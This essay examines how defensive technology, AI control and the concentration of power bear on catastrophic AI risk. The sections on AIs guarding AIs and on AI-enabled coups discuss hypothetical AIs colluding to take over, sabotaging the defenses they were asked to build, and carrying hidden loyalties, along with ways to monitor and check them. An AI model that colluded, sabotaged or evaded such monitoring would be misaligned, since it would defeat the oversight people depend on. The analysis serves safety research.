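The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. Suppose researchers see the danger six months before the best closed model can help with an attack, and open-weight models catch up seven months after that. Defenders then have 13 months, enough for a one-year program but not an 18-month one. Toner supports better forecasts and later open releases, both of which would give defenders more time.

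If AI improved twice as fast, the same 13 months would shrink to six and a half, but factories and hospitals might need as long as before to prepare. Dangers could also overlap. If a new one appeared every four months and each took a year to prepare for, defenders would always be working on three at once. Toner doesn't like humanity's chances if AI progress is that fast, and thinks a sudden improvement in models that are already widespread could leave no time to prepare.

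Toner also limits the argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have often adapted when criminals used new tools, but they have no experience with machines smarter than people, so Toner is much less confident that adaptation would stop an AI takeover.

### Making defense easier

Buterin wants defenses that work even when nobody trustworthy is in charge. He thinks inventors should speed up technology that is better for defense than for attack and that doesn't give more power to a central authority. He calls this approach "d/acc", which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

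He thinks decentralization depends on defense. Communities can stay independent where defense is easy, as in Switzerland, but where it is hard, he expects everyone to fight until the strongest party rules. Giving everyone powerful AI without improving defenses would therefore leave a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and staying in charge permanently.

Buterin illustrates the alternative with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Air filters are already common, and cheap testers warn people when the virus is in a room. The disease dies out although only 60 percent of people put on masks when warned and stay home when infected. For example, if each case would otherwise infect three people, filters might halve that to 1.5. If the cooperative 60 percent then cut their share of the spread by 70 percent, each case would infect about 0.9 others. The outbreak would shrink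 even if the other 40 percent ignored the advice, whereas preventive policing might fail because of one person.

Buterin objects to freedom tags because the people who control them may be the danger. In *My response to AI 2027*, he adds that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense and turn it against people. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that armor is better when it is practical, but that it often isn't. Societies rely on police to catch murderers, for example, because they can't make everybody impossible to kill. He would choose between the two approaches case by case.

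The choice matters most for weapons with no affordable defense. If there are ten serious kinds of weapon, and inventors have an independent 95 percent chance of finding a good defense against each, they have only about a 60 percent chance of finding defenses against all ten. Bostrom also wants protective technology to come first, but he says that order can't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection after both are fully developed.

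Buterin says the most compelling objection to d/acc is that superhuman AI might arrive within a few years, before people have built the defenses. So he also considers ways to slow dangerous AI. One is to make people legally liable for the harm it does. Liability would extend to the owners of any equipment the AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure their systems.

If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that lets it run only with weekly approval from each of three international bodies. The approval would cover every device or none, so nobody could use it to switch off only a rival. But any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's large-scale AI by withholding approval. So even a plan designed to avoid central control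 would rely on some in an emergency, though that power would be narrow and hard to use for anything else.

### When a defense makes an attack safer

A 2026 essay from The Course Correct criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that more defensive technology will more or less automatically make the world safer. It argues that each conflict has its own offense-defense balance, so a defense that helps in one can do harm in another. It gives the example of a border wall that frees a neighbor to use a biological weapon.

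The essay describes three imaginary countries. Countryland would have to spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace spends on defense, a balance of 3:1. Nationplace, which has concentrated on offense, could attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need to spend on defense, a balance of 1:6. The combined balance is the product of the two, 1:2. This is below 1:1, so both countries have more to gain from investing in attack than in defense.

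Countryland then builds walls along its borders with both neighbors. Attacking it now costs Nationplace as much as defense costs Countryland, so the combined balance becomes 3 × 1, or 3:1, and both countries do better to defend. But the third country, Stateground, has the biological weapon, and the walls make the disease much less likely to spread back to Stateground's own people. The combined balance between Countryland and Stateground therefore falls to perhaps 1:50.

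| Balance (attack : defense) | Before the walls | After the walls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countryland attacks Nationplace | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| Nationplace attacks Countryland | 1:6 | 1:1 |
| Combined, Countryland and Nationplace | 1:2 | 3:1 |
| Combined, Countryland and Stateground | 1:1 (assumed here) | 1:50 |
| Average of the two combined balances | 1:1.4 | 1:4 |

The average is a geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two combined balances. The Course Correct offers it as one possible measure of the whole system and says the right measure is an open question. The average is a poor measure of the risk of ruin, because when a single attack can do decisive harm, the most dangerous conflict matters more. If Countryland improved its combined balance with Nationplace to 50:1, the average would rise to 1:1, but Stateground's attack would take no more resources than before.

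The example shows that a defense can have this effect, but only if the attacker wants to use the weapon and is holding back for fear of its effects at home. The defense must also keep the harm on the victim's side. Walls do that if they stop people from crossing, but vaccines and clean air would also protect Countryland's people from the weapon. The essay suggests that Countryland could instead spend the money on protection from disease or ally with Stateground.

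The problem therefore arises mostly between states. A state with a good missile defense, for instance, may be more willing to strike first because it fears retaliation less. The Course Correct accepts that the majority is always the defender against a lone bioterrorist. Defenses would also do little to encourage an attacker who never feared infection.

A rogue AI that needs people to run power stations has a reason not to release a plague. Fully automating the stations so that they keep running during a pandemic would make society safer from human terrorists, but it would remove part of that reason. Stockpiling masks for the workers would protect the electricity supply without making the workers unnecessary.

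### Relying on AIs to guard against AIs

Many defenses will probably depend on AI, which again raises Carlsmith's worry that AIs strong enough to restrain one another may also be able to take over together.

Suppose people and their ordinary weapons have a strength of 20, and each of ten AIs has a strength of 10. People can stop any one AI without help. If each AI's strength grows to 30, people can no longer do this alone, but they and the other nine AIs have a combined strength of 290, so the world is still safe from any single AI. However, people now depend on the AIs not to act together, because all ten have a combined strength of 300.

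The number of AIs that would have to conspire depends on the offense-defense balance. If attackers need slightly more strength than defenders, six of the ten would be enough. If they need only a third as much, three would be enough, and if they need only a tenth, one could win alone. Technology that favors defense therefore protects people from groups of AIs as well as from single ones.

Carlsmith suggests limiting the AIs' ability to coordinate, for instance by denying them channels of communication that people can't monitor. He considers coordination between AIs a neglected research subject. He thinks such limits could be an important protection while AIs are only somewhat superhuman, but expects the limits to be hard to maintain once AIs are far more capable and work in settings people don't understand. The limits also wouldn't stop AIs that happened to rebel around the same time without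 communicating. The guards need some way to share warnings, so people would have to supervise their communication rather than forbid it.

Many developers may still build similar AIs. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would probably train their AIs with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden thought that if several superintelligent AIs were misaligned and none was aligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won.

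The AIs might also sabotage the defenses people asked them to build. Tom Davidson proposed a test in which a company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and has human experts make their own list. If the AI left out a very good idea, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could try to train the behavior away. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what an omission meant, since a misaligned AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Finnveden thought the test could help substantially if the whole company was determined to use it, and Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different.

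People can reduce their dependence by choosing defenses they can check. Engineers can measure whether an air filter removes germs even if they don't trust the AI that designed it. An AI that controls an army is much harder to check, because it may behave well until it has a chance to win.

### Whether concentrated power would be acceptable

Some people think concentrated power would be acceptable if offense dominates. They argue that deterrence may work among two or three powers but becomes less reliable as more actors get weapons that nobody can defend against. They conclude that a few governments, perhaps those of the United States and China, should monopolize the most powerful AI before it becomes cheap and prevent anyone else from building it. Everyone else could still use AI for work and medicine once the authorities had removed its dangerous abilities.

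Everyone else would then depend on the rulers' goodwill, but supporters of this view expect a little goodwill to be enough. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, 1 percent of its output would equal everything the world produces today. A few generous rulers could pay for everyone to live well. Their weapons would deter selfish rulers from stopping them, much as North Korea's weapons deter stronger countries from removing its government.

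This is a reason to think that concentrated power need not mean poverty. It doesn't show that people would be free, or that they could replace rulers who became cruel. It also depends on at least one generous ruler keeping enough power to protect everyone else, and those most willing to seize power may not be generous.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why people might be unable to resist such a coup. Even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Leaders of an AI project could also build hidden loyalties into their systems and have each generation pass those loyalties on to the next, until the armed forces were using systems that had them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a political takeover. Coups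 have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, because the rest of the army didn't intervene.

Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI. It advises governments not to centralize AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems. A coup in the leading country might eventually give the people who led it control of the rest of the world, so a monopoly meant to stop small actors could help a very small group take over.

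These recommendations conflict with nonproliferation only if sharing access means giving it to everybody. Kokotajlo, for example, wants countries to regulate advanced AI together, through an arrangement that would be a single dominant power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. The commenter Noah Weinberger replied that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, which makes a binding treaty hard to achieve. The same veto would also make it harder for one government to use the arrangement against the others.

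In a simple model, a small number of powers could be safer than either one or many. Suppose each holder of dangerous AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing ruin in any year. Suppose a sole holder would also have a 2 percent yearly chance of seizing permanent control, and that this risk is divided by the number of holders because they check one another.

| Holders | Yearly risk of ruin | Yearly risk of takeover | Approximate total |
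| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.002% | 63% |

The model's figures are invented, and people may not consider ruin and takeover equally bad. But in the model, if better defenses cut each holder's chance of causing ruin to 0.01 percent, the safest number of holders rises from four or five to about 14. Defensive technology would then let more powers coexist, as Buterin hopes. But the holders would have to remain real rivals, because four governments that agreed to rule together would be nearly as dangerous as one.
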